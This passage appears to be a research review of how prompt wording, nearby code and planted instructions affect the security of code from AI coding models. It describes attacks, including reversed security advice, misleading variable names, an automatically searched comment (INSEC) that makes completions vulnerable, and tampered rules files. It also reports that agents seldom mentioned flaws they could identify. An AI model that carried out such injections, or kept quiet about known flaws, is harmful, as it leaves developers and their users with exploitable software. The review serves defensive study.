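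One of the rises has a simpler cause. To write the comments that mention insecure practices, GPT-4o had to act as a security expert and list every vulnerability with its CWE number and an example exploit. In the printed example, a comment above an injectable database query identifies the line as a SQL injection vulnerability. This comment helps PromSec, which is designed to repair vulnerable code.

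Tessa and colleagues tested dead-code variants only on PromSec, and every variant raised its security rate. In their conclusion, they nevertheless name dead code as a simple attack that significantly degrades security.

All these rates come from static analysers, and the share of weaknesses they miss can be larger than the effects of the attacks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the developers of SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's programs with CodeQL and in 73.84% when they checked by hand.

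### The joint test under attack

Tessa and colleagues then repeated their joint test on CodeSecEval with two of the attacks, reversed advice and novice phrasing. In the table, "consensus" is the stricter rate that is supposed to require a pass from every check. All figures are percentages of the expected outputs.

| Method | Measure | Ordinary prompts | Reversed advice | Novice phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
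| SVEN | Consensus | 7.0% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| SVEN | Passed unit tests | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SVEN | Produced any output | 79.4% | 63.0% | 55.5% |
| SafeCoder | Consensus | 10.2% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| SafeCoder | Passed unit tests | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | Produced any output | 73.4% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| PromSec | Consensus | 15.5% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| PromSec | Passed unit tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
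| PromSec | Produced any output | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The abstract's "3 to 17%" refers to the consensus scores under attack, which range from 3.4% to 17.6%. On ordinary prompts the scores already ranged from 7.0% to 15.5%. SVEN and PromSec both score higher under reversed advice than without it. In one passage, Tessa and colleagues write that SVEN's rate "drops to 9.3%" under reversed advice, but their table shows it rising from 7.0%.

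Scoring accounts for at least nine-tenths of the total fall in every case, and the attacks account for the rest. On ordinary prompts, 66.3% of SVEN's expected outputs passed when CodeQL was the only check. The consensus rule cuts this to 7.0%, a loss of 59.3 points without any attack, and novice phrasing lowers it by another 3.6 points. SafeCoder loses 54.6 points from scoring and 5.9 from novice phrasing, while PromSec loses 83.0 and 0.3.

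This split, measured in percentage points, understates the attacks' effect, because a method that starts at 7% can lose at most 7 points. In relative terms, novice phrasing halves SVEN's consensus score and cuts SafeCoder's by more than half.

The consensus scores are also faulty, since they exceed the unit-test scores that should cap them (10.2% against 3.0% for SafeCoder on ordinary prompts). The attacked runs contain the same error and suggest its cause. In all four attacked runs of SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus score equals, to the decimal, the rate at which GPT-4o rated the code secure. The column apparently reports that rate, whether or not the code works. PromSec's consensus scores don't match GPT-4o's rates, but a score of 17.6% is also impossible when only 3.1% passed the unit tests.

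The unit-test scores fall in all six comparisons. PromSec drops from 13.3% to 3.1% under reversed advice, even though its consensus score rises in that condition. If the abstract had used unit tests, it would have reported a fall from 3.0–13.3% to 1.3–4.8%. The final range is worse than the published one, and the attacks on SVEN and PromSec look more damaging. The choice of scoring method still affects the results far more than the prompt changes do. On ordinary prompts, PromSec scores 85 points lower on the unit tests than on CodeQL, and reversed advice lowers its unit-test score by another 10.

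These percentages represent very few programs. SVEN and SafeCoder each had 670 expected outputs. SVEN's unit-test score fell from 5.8% to 1.3%, or from about 39 programs to 9. SafeCoder went from about 20 programs to 19 under reversed advice. Ten answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so three or four tasks could explain SVEN's whole drop.

Recomputing the consensus column would show where the error is. Tessa and colleagues posted the audit in January 2026 and wrote that their code is available, but they give no address for it. Four of the five wrote the position paper later that year, in which they still cite the audit as a preprint and don't repeat its consensus scores.

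### Missing answers and missing instructions

SafeCoder produced output for 45.7% of the expected programs under novice phrasing, compared with 73.4% on ordinary prompts. Counting an empty answer as a failure makes sense for a developer who needs the code, but an empty answer doesn't help the attacker in the audit's threat model, who wants insecure code.

Missing outputs also distort the security rates. CodeQL passed 64.8% of SafeCoder's expected outputs on ordinary prompts and 37.3% under novice phrasing. Tessa and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model relies heavily on instruction-like wording, but most of it comes from missing outputs. Among the programs that SafeCoder did write, CodeQL passed 88% on ordinary prompts and 82% under novice phrasing. By the same calculation, SVEN's pass rate rises from 84% on ordinary prompts to 89% under novice phrasing and 97% under reversed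 advice.

For all three methods, both attacks reduced the share of expected outputs in which CodeQL detected a vulnerability. GPT-4o flagged far more code as insecure than CodeQL did, but the share of SVEN's expected outputs it flagged also fell, from 72.2% on ordinary prompts to 53.7% with reversed advice and 52.1% with novice phrasing. Much of this drop is explained by SVEN writing fewer programs under attack. Still, an attacker who wanted as much insecure code as possible from SVEN would have got more by using the CodeSecEval prompts unchanged.

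This is hard to reconcile with SVEN's original scenarios, where reversed advice lowered its score by 13 points on the same analyser. The tasks differ, but the altered CodeSecEval prompts may have changed more than the advice. Tessa and colleagues say that their attacks keep the task and the tests fixed, but the prompts they print for `confirmAuth`, the login-token task, don't support this.

The original prompt describes each step and names the header that holds the token, `AuthToken`. The version with reversed advice replaces this description with a comment that tells the model to skip verifying where the data came from, then warns that skipping this check is a serious security risk. The novice version asks the model to decode the token and load user data from it with cPickle, but doesn't name the header.

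The prompt with the reversed advice didn't mention `AuthToken`, the header that the test supplied. SVEN's program looked for a header called `authorization` and SafeCoder's looked for `__serialized__`, so both failed. An experienced programmer given the same prompt would have failed too. The reversed advice didn't introduce the vulnerability either, because both models had already used the unsafe loader on the ordinary prompt, which called for it.

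Novice phrasing removed that vulnerability from SVEN's program. Although the question mentioned cPickle, SVEN wrote a different kind of login check, which looks up a user in a database and compares the submitted password directly with the stored one. This suggests that the database stores passwords as plain text, which is a less dangerous flaw than letting a stranger run commands on the server.

The only description in the prompt for PromSec's 2048-bit key script is a comment to skip using a strong encryption algorithm, but PromSec did not follow it. Tessa and colleagues present this as an original prompt, though it looks like one with reversed advice.

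Two printed tasks are too few to tell how many of the 67 prompts lost their description. If many did, this would explain much of the fall in the unit-test scores, because a model that doesn't know what to write will produce many programs that run but give wrong answers. Among programs that were generated and ran without crashing, the share that passed the unit tests fell under reversed advice from 17% to 5% for SVEN and from 33% to 11% for PromSec, while SafeCoder stayed at about 8%.

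### What carries over to current models

The audited systems run on old, weak models, and in the position paper Tessa and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about production systems from small ones. The missing answers probably wouldn't occur in frontier models, which would rarely return nothing because a comment had become a question. Bad advice may be a bigger problem for better models, since they can also be better at following bad instructions.

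Older models without hardening show this pattern. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) gave four models either comments that told them to write insecure code or hinted at it, or vulnerable programs as examples. The share of vulnerable outputs rose from 12.0% to 18.3% for CodeLlama-7B, from 0% to 68.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 0% to 40.0% for GPT-4.

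The CodeLlama result also offers a rough substitute for the comparison with an unhardened model that the audit lacks. SafeCoder, which is built on CodeLlama-7B, lost 8.4 points to reversed advice, and the unhardened model did 6.3 points worse under these attacks. The tasks and attacks differ, but the drops are close enough to suggest that SafeCoder's loss may have little to do with its hardening.

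Direct instructions, such as the comment "Use string concatenation for SQL queries", led GPT-4 to write vulnerable code in 80% of trials, while subtle hints and vulnerable examples each did so in 10%. The overall rate is uncertain because it was reported as 40.0%, but these three rates average 33% and each attack had the same number of trials. Whether obeying an instruction to write insecure code counts as a failure depends on the security criterion.

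Prompt wording had less effect on newer models in a test of cryptographic code. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 150 tasks, each written in three versions, with insecure, neutral or secure guidance. The insecure guidance is the kind a hurried colleague might give, such as to disable certificate validation for compatibility. Across seven models, 76.9% of programs were vulnerable with insecure guidance, 74.2% with neutral and 71.7% with secure.

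The three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, all wrote vulnerable programs more often with insecure guidance than with neutral guidance, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Among the four commercial models, only GPT-5.1 did worse with insecure guidance, as its rate rose from 68.8% to 77.1%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 Codex fell, with Codex going from 73.6% to 65.3%.

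That doesn't prove these models ignore bad advice. A program counts as vulnerable if GPT-4o, the judge, finds any of 58 types of flaw in it. Most programs written from neutral prompts already had at least one, so a model could follow the bad advice and add another flaw without changing its score. In the experiment by Del Orbe and colleagues, GPT-4 started from 0% on benign prompts, which left far more room for a rise.

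*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with requests that conflict with good security practice, such as storing credentials locally for convenience. Of the resulting programs, 52% were vulnerable, compared with 66% for requests that were merely vague. The two sets contain different tasks and neither has a neutral version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the insecure request, but it suggests that explicitly asking for something insecure isn't always the worst case.

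Ma and colleagues then rewrote the conflicting requests to include security guidance, a simple form of hardening. The vulnerable share of outputs fell by only 12 points, to 40%. They also report that up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the guidance, which they interpret as limited robustness. But chance could explain all of the 19%, because they sampled the outputs before and after separately. If 48% are secure before and 40% are vulnerable after, pairing them at random gives 0.48 × 0.40, or about 19%.

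Security reminders have also done little against a deliberate attack on coding agents. *NameTrap* (2026) used misleading variable names to make an insecure choice look like an established project convention. It tested the attack on ten language models in three agents, with and without a sentence telling the agent to avoid CWE vulnerabilities. On average, the attack produced the targeted weakness in 22.3% of attempts without the reminder and 19.2% with it.

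The reminder's effect varied widely around the average. It lowered the success rate in 13 of the 30 combinations and raised it in 15. With Gemma-4-31B in the OpenCode agent, the rate fell from 75.0% to 30.0%, but with a related model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it rose from 47.5% to 62.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code always wrote code that loads stored objects unsafely, with or without the reminder. The names do not conflict with the reminder, because an agent that relies on the project's conventions may treat its code as already secure.

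Newer hardening methods often look up security information for each task. One of them, CodeGuarder, gives the model explanations of vulnerabilities and examples of vulnerable and repaired code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* tested CodeGuarder on four open-weight models and found the trade-off seen with SVEN. It reports that CodeGuarder broke enough programs to cancel most of its security gains, even without adversarial prompts.

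Retrieval has also worked against adversarial prompts in a narrower task, stopping models from using software packages that don't exist. Invented names are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes 4,000 adversarial prompts in which the user tells the model to install a made-up package. Without a defence, the rate of invented packages ranged from 46.6% to 92.5%, depending on the model and the programming language. The increase was especially large for models that did well on ordinary prompts, so a good score on those prompts was little assurance that a model would resist adversarial ones.

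Grounding the model in retrieved package information gave strong resistance, even for a model with 4 billion parameters. This defence has an advantage over SVEN and SafeCoder because a package's existence can be checked against a registry however the user words the request, while no such list can show whether a new login function is secure.

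## Ordinary changes in wording and surrounding code

Tessa and colleagues tested hardened models with student-style prompts, using GPT-4o to look for wording that could lead to vulnerable code. Most developers aren't looking for such wording, but their prompts still vary because they make typos, leave out phrases and type the same request in different projects. Most benchmarks use one clean version of each request, so they may not show how much the security of the code depends on this variation.

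Much of the evidence on wording comes from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of weakness. Each prompt gives a function's name and inputs and describes what it should do, without mentioning security. One set of tests checks that the function works. Another checks for the weakness by running the function on an input that would reveal it and, for example, timing the program or watching for reads outside an array. Every task also comes with two working solutions, one secure and one insecure, to show that the task can be done safely and that the tests can distinguish secure code from insecure code.

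CWEval tests each program for both security and functionality, which exposed a loss that SafeCoder's developers had missed. SafeCoder lowered CodeLlama-7B's secure-and-functional rate from 13.8% to 7.4%, mainly because far fewer programs worked.

Newer models do much better on the benchmark, but none has solved it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports results for 32 models. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that work but fail the security test ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

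### Typos

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) altered the CWEval prompts one token at a time, trying 18 changes on every token. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for a similar one. Earlier work on reworded prompts, such as the ReCode benchmark, had checked only whether the code still worked.

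They used three open coding models, CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B), at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The same prompt then nearly always gives the same result, so a different result probably comes from the change in the prompt. Qwen3-Coder was the strongest of the three. On the original prompts, 88% of its Python programs worked and 56% were both secure and functional, compared with 62% and 33% in C.

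In one Python task, the function has to unpack an archive into a folder. DeepSeek-Coder's original program checked that each file would land inside that folder. When the word "otherwise," in the description became "otherwiseV", the model left out the check. An archive containing a file named `../../etc/passwd` could then overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer. (The original check was imperfect too. It compared paths character by character, so it would accept a neighbouring folder whose name started with the same letters. It passed the benchmark's test, which is all that "secure" means here.)

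In a C++ task, changing "path" to "LotY" in the prompt made Qwen3-Coder paste a user's text into a shell command instead of passing it separately, as it had before. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the typo removed the cue that the path was untrusted. But the altered prompt still describes the directory as user-provided in two places, so the cause is unclear.

Some changes made the code safer. One Python task is to build a web address that includes a user ID. Qwen3-Coder originally inserted the ID without checking it, but most changes to the words "user ID" or to the example ID led it to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. In a similar C task, most changes to the example inputs instead removed a check.

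These examples show that a typo can matter, but not how often. A Python prompt has about 100 tokens for Qwen3-Coder, so 18 changes per token make about 1,800 variants. If each change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the outcome, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.999^1800, or about 83%, while a developer who makes one typo would face a risk of 0.1%.

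In the paper's main heatmaps, a task counts as affected if at least 10 changes altered the outcome, or about 0.6% of a prompt's variants. Sternfeld and colleagues also plot the average share of changes that altered an outcome. This would be a better guide to the risk of a typical typo, but they show it only as bars without printed values. In Python, many tasks were affected, but each by only a small share of the changes. Go had fewer affected tasks, with a larger share of changes altering the outcome in each.

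Some tasks were much more sensitive than the 0.1% example. For a later experiment, the researchers needed combinations of model, language and task in which at least 10% of changes altered whether the code was both secure and functional, and they found them for 18 kinds of task. That share includes changes that simply broke the program, which a developer would be more likely to notice than a missing security check.

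According to Sternfeld and colleagues, the changes did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Typos may still not lower the average score, because the researchers measured harm only among tasks that originally passed and improvement only among those that originally failed, and the second group is often larger. DeepSeek-Coder passed 38.7% of the Python tasks. If changes made 5% of its passes fail and 3% of its failures pass, the two effects would almost cancel out. A benchmark's average could then be about right for prompts with typos, even though individual results might change.

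At temperature 0, a tiny change to the prompt can switch a model between two almost equally likely programs. The researchers therefore repeated the test at temperature 0.8, with ten programs for each prompt and a correction for the large number of comparisons. A similar share of tasks still had prompt changes with a statistically significant effect, so near-ties can't explain all of the results. The models are well behind the current frontier, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a supplementary test, the outcomes of gpt-oss (120B) changed more often than those of Qwen2.5-Coder (3B).

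### Predicting the flaw before the model writes it

Sternfeld and colleagues also recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before it had written any code. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from this state whether the finished program would be both secure and functional.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that led to a good program than to a randomly chosen prompt that led to a bad one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

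The mean AUC was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, such as SQL injection, where the program must check or clean user input. It was 0.674 for insecure defaults, where the flaw comes from one local choice, such as a weak encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a function, including any checks, before it starts to write, but picks a key length or an algorithm only when it reaches that point.

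The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. The researchers sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, nine in each, and the groups' scores overlap. For example, the probes did better on broken AES encryption (0.761), an insecure default, than on XPath injection (0.640), an input-handling flaw. The researchers trained probes only for the sensitive combinations described above, so the averages don't apply to all prompts. An AUC of 0.75 would be too low for a reliable warning system, though the probes might help developers decide which programs to review first.

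### Missing phrases

Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, made larger changes. They used a parser to divide 150 prompts into grammatical units, such as noun phrases and subordinate clauses, and deleted one unit at a time, which gave 4,320 shortened prompts. Three open models (Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote 40,230 programs in C, Java and Python from the original and shortened prompts. The researchers used CodeQL to check the programs for vulnerabilities but did not test whether they worked.

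Most deletions made little difference to security. In Python, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene. These increases appear in the paper's table, although its text describes the shortened Python prompts as safer. In Java, the rate was nearly unchanged for Qwen and fell slightly for Phi-4. It rose from 5.5% to almost 10% for Athene, though the lower figure comes from just 7 vulnerable programs. CodeQL flagged so little of the C code that the researchers couldn't test for an effect.

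The deletions may not have caused even the increases in Python. Each model wrote only 150 programs from the original Python prompts, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Long prompts also contain more units to delete, so they make up a larger share of the shortened set. If long prompts describe riskier programs, the shortened set would score worse even if the deletions had no effect.

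The same problem affects the paper's strongest result, about the position of deletions. In Python, deletions from later sentences went with more vulnerable code, up to 100% for some positions. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that the end of a prompt carries important security information. But only prompts with at least six sentences can have deletions from the sixth, and they compared the resulting programs with the rest of the dataset, not with programs from the same prompts. Some of these long prompts may have produced vulnerable code even without deletions. In Java, the risk was higher for deletions from the first sentence, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, but the comparison has the same weakness.

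In Python, the type of unit deleted also had some significant effects. Deleting phrases built on words such as "how" or "when" raised the vulnerability rate by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, although the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 27 programs per model. Deleting a verb phrase raised it by 12% for Qwen and 15% for Phi-4. Deleting noun phrases or prepositional phrases had almost no effect. In Java, the type of unit made no significant difference, and the size of the deleted unit rarely mattered in either language. Cicalese and colleagues left out of their discussion any significant result in which a deletion was associated with safer code.

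Deleting a phrase can also change the request. Cicalese and colleagues list "validate", "authorized" and "only if" as examples of wording that a deletion can remove. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that deletes an account only if the user owns it. If that condition is removed, a program that deletes any account satisfies the shortened prompt. This is a risk for developers who shorten prompts carelessly, but it isn't evidence that the model is unstable. The "otherwiseV" typo is better evidence of instability because it leaves the meaning of the request unchanged.

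### Adding a security hint

Developers can also add a sentence that asks for secure code. Peng and colleagues tested this on CWEval with a short instruction to make the code secure and free of vulnerabilities. The table gives the results for a single attempt.

| Model | Functional, no hint | Functional, with hint | Secure and functional, no hint | Secure and functional, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
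| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% | 75.2% | 44.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 68.2% | 35.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% | 65.8% | 39.6% | 36.9% |

The hint helped three of these older models by up to 4 points. Llama's joint score fell because its loss in working programs outweighed its gain in security. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 9.8 points when only one of its ten attempts had to succeed, which suggests that the hint made secure solutions possible on more tasks but did not make them reliable.

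Three of the four newer agents that Wu and colleagues retested gained more from a hint. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested a full paragraph of requirements aligned with guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common web security risks. The paragraph cut reported security problems by about a third across 400 web applications built with two coding tools, but that count doesn't show whether the applications still worked.

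More detailed security instructions can leave fewer programs working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested detailed security requirements on 28 BaxBench tasks. Among the programs that worked, 86% withstood every exploit, compared with 65% without a reminder. But the number of programs that were both secure and functional barely changed, at 18 with the requirements and 17 without. These figures imply that 21 programs worked with the requirements and 26 without them. When an agent wrote the code, the pattern was the same in both web frameworks tested. The samples are small, so they don't rule out a modest benefit. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the paper on the SusVibes benchmark, uses a one-sentence reminder, partly because prompts optimised for security might make agents worse at the task itself.

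A benchmark without a hint may therefore underestimate the security of code generated for a developer who routinely includes one. The size of the error depends on the model, and for some models the hint has no effect or makes the code less secure.

### When the nearby code is insecure

Even when a prompt is benign, a single line in the project files or other context the model reads can affect whether its code is secure. In a Python task in CWEval, the supplied code imports an unsafe loader for YAML files. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that 80% of the working Python programs for this type of weakness were insecure, mostly because the models used that loader. In JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure.

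Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how context affects coding agents by keeping the task the same and changing only the security of similar code nearby. Their first experiment used 96 web backend tasks, made from 24 applications in four programming frameworks. The agent had to build a new application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. These were unrelated to the task but shared at least one possible type of weakness with it. Each came in a secure and an insecure version, both of which worked. The researchers also ran every task without any finished applications alongside.

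Insecure neighbouring code lowered the secure-and-functional rate by an average of 3.4 points (4.5 for GLM 5.3, 3.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.1 for Claude Opus 5). Secure neighbouring code raised it by an average of 4.4 points, with a 9.0-point rise for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap between the two was 7.8 points.

Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so a drop of 3.4 points is about ten programs and could be chance for any one agent. But all three agents showed a drop. When the prompt also told them to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than writing worse code in general when they see bad code.

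The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video processor FFmpeg and the document processor Ghostscript. For each of 20 tasks, the researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. They made two versions of each task, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. Each of five agents attempted every version five times.

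The average gap was 35.4 percentage points, with a range of 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a rate of 91% when the nearby code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. In this experiment, a program passed if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the old flaw. No tests checked whether the program worked as intended, so these percentages are not secure-and-functional rates.

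One of the tasks shows how directly the flaw can spread. In OpenSC, software for smart cards, the agent had to add a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. The path is stored in a fixed amount of memory, so the program should first check that there is room. Another file contained almost the same code, which in outline was:

```c
if (no_room_for_two_more_bytes(path)) return ERROR;  // secure copy only
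append_two_bytes(path, file_id);
```

GPT-5.6 Sol found that file in both copies of the project and reused its code. In the secure copy, it reproduced the file's check, and the program withstood the attack. The program crashed in the insecure copy, where the file had no check.

### Why the C and C++ gap is so large

The 35.4-point gap between insecure and secure surrounding code should be compared with the 7.8-point gap in the backend tasks, not the 3.4-point loss, which is relative to having no neighbouring applications. The tasks also differ, because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill a hole in a C project but can build a separate web application without looking at the ones next to it.

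Sun and colleagues also selected the C and C++ tasks to make copying possible. They started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities and kept the 804 whose repair changed a single function. A text search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20 in which the similar code did a similar job and the project contained enough information to write a safe version. They then edited the similar code so that it was all secure in one copy and all insecure in the other.

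This selection was a sensible way to find out whether agents copy flaws, because a test of copying needs something to copy. But it means that 35.4 points is not an estimate for C and C++ code in general. About 31% of the single-function cases had similar code nearby, and about 40% of those reviewed made the final set, which suggests that roughly one case in eight would qualify. If context had no effect in the others, a rough calculation puts the average gap over all cases between 4 and 5 points. Context probably has some effect in the other cases too, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the selection.

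Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 145 tasks from 51 projects, with each task based on a published vulnerability. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness as the code to be written, although the benchmark did not require this. Adding one insecure example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also included the correct safeguard. Removing the safeguard lowered the share of programs that were both secure and functional by up to 8.1 points. Security-related code from an unrelated project had almost no effect.

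Missing context can do as much harm as bad context. One task is to read the dimensions of a GIF image, and the request doesn't mention that a faulty file might give a width of zero. The project's other image readers reject zero. When GPT-5.4 was given code that included such a check, it added one every time. With four other selections of code from the project, it never did, and a zero-width image broke the program. In 99 of the 145 tasks, the security requirement could be worked out only from code outside the file being edited. Coding agents, which choose what to read, came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs.

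### What instructions and reviews can fix

Developers often ask an agent to match the style of a project. In the C and C++ tasks, this request widened the gap between secure and insecure context to 39–55 points. In the backend tasks, it doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so whether the request is wise depends on how secure the existing code is.

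Sun and colleagues tried two warnings. One told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs, and the other was a general hint to follow security best practices. Either warning shrank the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 11 and 32 percentage points. The general hint helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, raising its rate to 100% with secure code nearby and 68% with insecure code nearby, but about a third of its programs in the insecure projects still had the flaw.

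In the backend tasks, the warning about existing code also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to match its style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, secure or not, whereas a careful programmer would have copied the safe parts and fixed the rest.

The agents often had the knowledge to do this. After three of them had written vulnerable C or C++ code, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs. They identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%. Unless someone asked, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

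When the researchers instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Models may be wrong about why they did something, but the experiment supports this explanation, since changing only the similar code changed the results.

A review before the agent finishes might therefore catch many of these flaws. The researchers requested reviews only of code they already knew was vulnerable, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how often an agent would report a bug in safe code. An attacker could exploit the same habit of copying by planting insecure code for the agent to find.

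## Instructions that a third party plants in the prompt

Developers have little reason to attack their own assistants, but a third party can do so through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions through an editor extension, a downloaded instruction file, a bug report or a shared repository. The full prompt is then adversarial, although the developer's part is benign.

The insecure neighbouring code in the previous section needed no attacker, but an attacker who plants text can try many versions beforehand and use the most damaging one.

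An injection can make the assistant write vulnerable code, which the developer accepts and later releases. It can also let an attacker hijack the agent to run commands, for instance to send private files to a stranger. Only the vulnerable code is a failure of secure code generation, since a hijacked agent can do great harm even when all the code it writes for the developer is safe. Most published injection rates for coding agents measure hijacking, so they don't show how often an injection leads to vulnerable code.

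### A comment that makes completions vulnerable

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measures the first outcome most clearly. Its attack, INSEC, targets assistants that complete code as the developer types. The attacker can alter the text on its way to the model but cannot see or change the model. A malicious editor extension would be in this position, and so would a service that resells access to someone else's model.

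The threat model sets three conditions for success:

1. The assistant must often suggest vulnerable code where security matters.
2. It must still write working code, or the developer will notice a problem or stop using it.
3. The attack must add little delay or computing cost. This rules out secretly replacing the assistant with a malicious model, which would need to be as good and as fast as the commercial one.

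INSEC adds the same short comment to every request. The attacker finds the comment beforehand with an automated search, which tries many candidates on a few sample tasks and keeps those that produce the most vulnerable code. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the search cost at most $5.80 per type of weakness.

A malicious extension can already run commands on the developer's computer, but an attacker may still use it to plant instructions in the prompt, because the resulting vulnerability can outlast the extension. Once the developer releases the program, the flaw is on other people's machines, and it looks like an ordinary mistake. Someone who only relays requests to the model may also have no other access to the developer's computer.

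Jenko and colleagues tested 16 CWEs, each in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go or C/C++. They prepared 12 tasks for each weakness and used four to search for the comment, four to tune the method and four for the final test. They collected 100 completions for each test task and checked them with CodeQL queries for that weakness. In a manual check of 50 results, 98% of the vulnerabilities that CodeQL reported were real.

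To test whether the assistant still worked, they removed one line at a time from correct solutions to HumanEval's programming exercises, translated into the same languages. The model had to fill the gap, and unit tests checked the result. Their measure compares the model with itself:

function retained = share of tasks solved under attack / share of tasks solved without it

The attack raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's share of vulnerable completions from 22% to 73%, with almost no loss of function. That is a 51-point drop in the security rate. Reversed advice, the most harmful rewording that Tessa and colleagues tried on SVEN's own scenarios, lowered the security rate by about 13 points. The models and tasks differ, but an automated search for the worst input seems much more effective than a plausible piece of bad advice.

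In one example, the model normally completed a database query with a placeholder, as in version B of the mailing-list code. When the comment was present, it instead pasted the visitor's text into the query, as in version A.

GitHub Copilot also lost almost none of its functional correctness under attack. The open models lost more, up to 22%, though larger versions of StarCoder2 lost less than smaller ones. The attack's effect on security varied by weakness. Under attack, CodeLlama-7B wrote vulnerable code more than 90% of the time for over a third of the 16 CWEs. For two others, its rate was already high and the attack did not raise it.

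The attacker doesn't need unlimited access to the target model. Comments developed on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's code that was vulnerable to 55% and 59%, respectively. The attacker also doesn't have to guess exactly which weakness will matter. Combining the comments for four CWEs still worked well, and combining all 16 nearly doubled the normal rate of vulnerable code, though the code lost some functionality.

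### Why a benign test misses the attack

A functional test with ordinary inputs can't reveal the attack, because both versions of the mailing-list code pass it. A developer who tried the compromised assistant on HumanEval's exercises would find nothing wrong either.

A benign security test would also miss the attack, because its prompt wouldn't contain the planted comment. It would report the 22%, which would be accurate for a developer with a clean editor but 51 points too low for one with a compromised editor, at least on tasks like these. Jenko and colleagues don't estimate how many developers have compromised editors, so their result can't show how much benign tests overstate security on average.

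The study also measured vulnerabilities on one set of tasks and function on another, a gap similar to the one in the original tests of SVEN. The function tests show that the assistant kept working on ordinary code, which stealth requires, but they don't establish how many of the vulnerable completions worked. Some of the 73% may have been broken as well as insecure.

These models are now outdated. The study tested Copilot as it was in June 2024 and left coding agents to future work. The nearest equivalent for agents is *NameTrap*'s attack with misleading variable names, which doesn't require a compromised editor because the names are in the project's own code.

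### Rules files that lead to an attacker's package

Developers often give a coding agent a rules file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. Good rules files take effort to write, so people download them from public repositories and marketplaces. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone tampers with such a file.

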